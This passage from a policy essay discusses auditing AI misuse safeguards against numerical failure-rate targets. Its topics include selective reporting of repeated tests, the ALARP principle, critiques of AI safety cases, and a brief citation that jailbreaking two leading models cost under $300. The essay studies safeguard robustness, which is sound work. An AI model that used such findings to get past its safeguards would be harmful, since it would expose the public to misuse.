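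A developer can also pass by repeating the test. A safeguard with a true 5% failure rate has only a 5% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. If the developer can repeat the whole test ten times and report the best result, the chance of reporting a run with no failures rises to 39%. An auditor can prevent this by registering each test before it starts and publishing every result. The same problem arises if a developer can hire five auditors and publish only one of their reports.

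Some developers would improve their safeguards until they met the target and then stop. Builders routinely do the same, which is fine if the target is right, because further safety would cost more than it is worth. But a first target based on poor data is likely to be too loose, and stopping there would then do harm. The authority could borrow the British ALARP principle and require developers that meet the target to make further improvements unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

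A minimum also matters most for developers furthest below it. In FAR.AI's tests, two of four leading models cost less than $300 to break. If a target made the two developers with the strongest safeguards slightly less ambitious but raised the other two to a decent level, the public would probably be safer, because attackers can choose which model to use.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, though it credits the company with a comparatively detailed safety framework. It asks Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. A published numerical threshold would make such retreats easier to notice.

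### Borrowing the form of a safety case

A developer would probably present its evidence to the auditor as a safety case. British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries have since adopted them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have borrowed the name and diagrams but little of the method.

In other industries, engineers start by identifying hazards, the ways a system could contribute to harm. They assess and reduce each one, decide how much risk is acceptable, and watch for changes until they retire the system. The safety case collects evidence from all these steps. AI safety cases usually begin when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests have not found a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, where test flights without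 a crash are only part of the evidence and safety comes from decisions engineers made throughout development.

They also find gaps in the arguments. One published example bases its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly on test results, without explaining why the tests would have revealed the danger. A safety case like this can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

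The criticism applies only partly to the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues. They do estimate how attackers cause harm, and the developer in their example keeps testing after release. But they start with a finished assistant and consider one kind of attacker, the slow novice. A fuller hazard analysis would also consider experts, employees who abuse their access and thieves who copy the model. It might lead the developer to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that less depends on the safeguards. A developer that starts its analysis just before release can no longer do that cheaply.

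Feakins and colleagues are also wary of turning safety arguments into rigid standards, because a safety case is meant to change with the system and its setting. A target failure probability is less rigid than a list of required classifiers, since it lets the developer decide how to meet it. In the process they describe, engineers set an acceptable level of risk after identifying the hazards, because a number can cover only the failures somebody has thought to include.

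Most structural designers never have to do this analysis themselves. ASCE 7 lists the hazards, including snow, wind, floods and earthquakes, and a designer who follows it benefits from the lessons of more than a century of collapses. Even so, the list did not include tornado loads until 2022. AI developers have no comparable list, and an auditor who checked only the hazards a developer had listed could approve a system even though the developer had overlooked a serious one.
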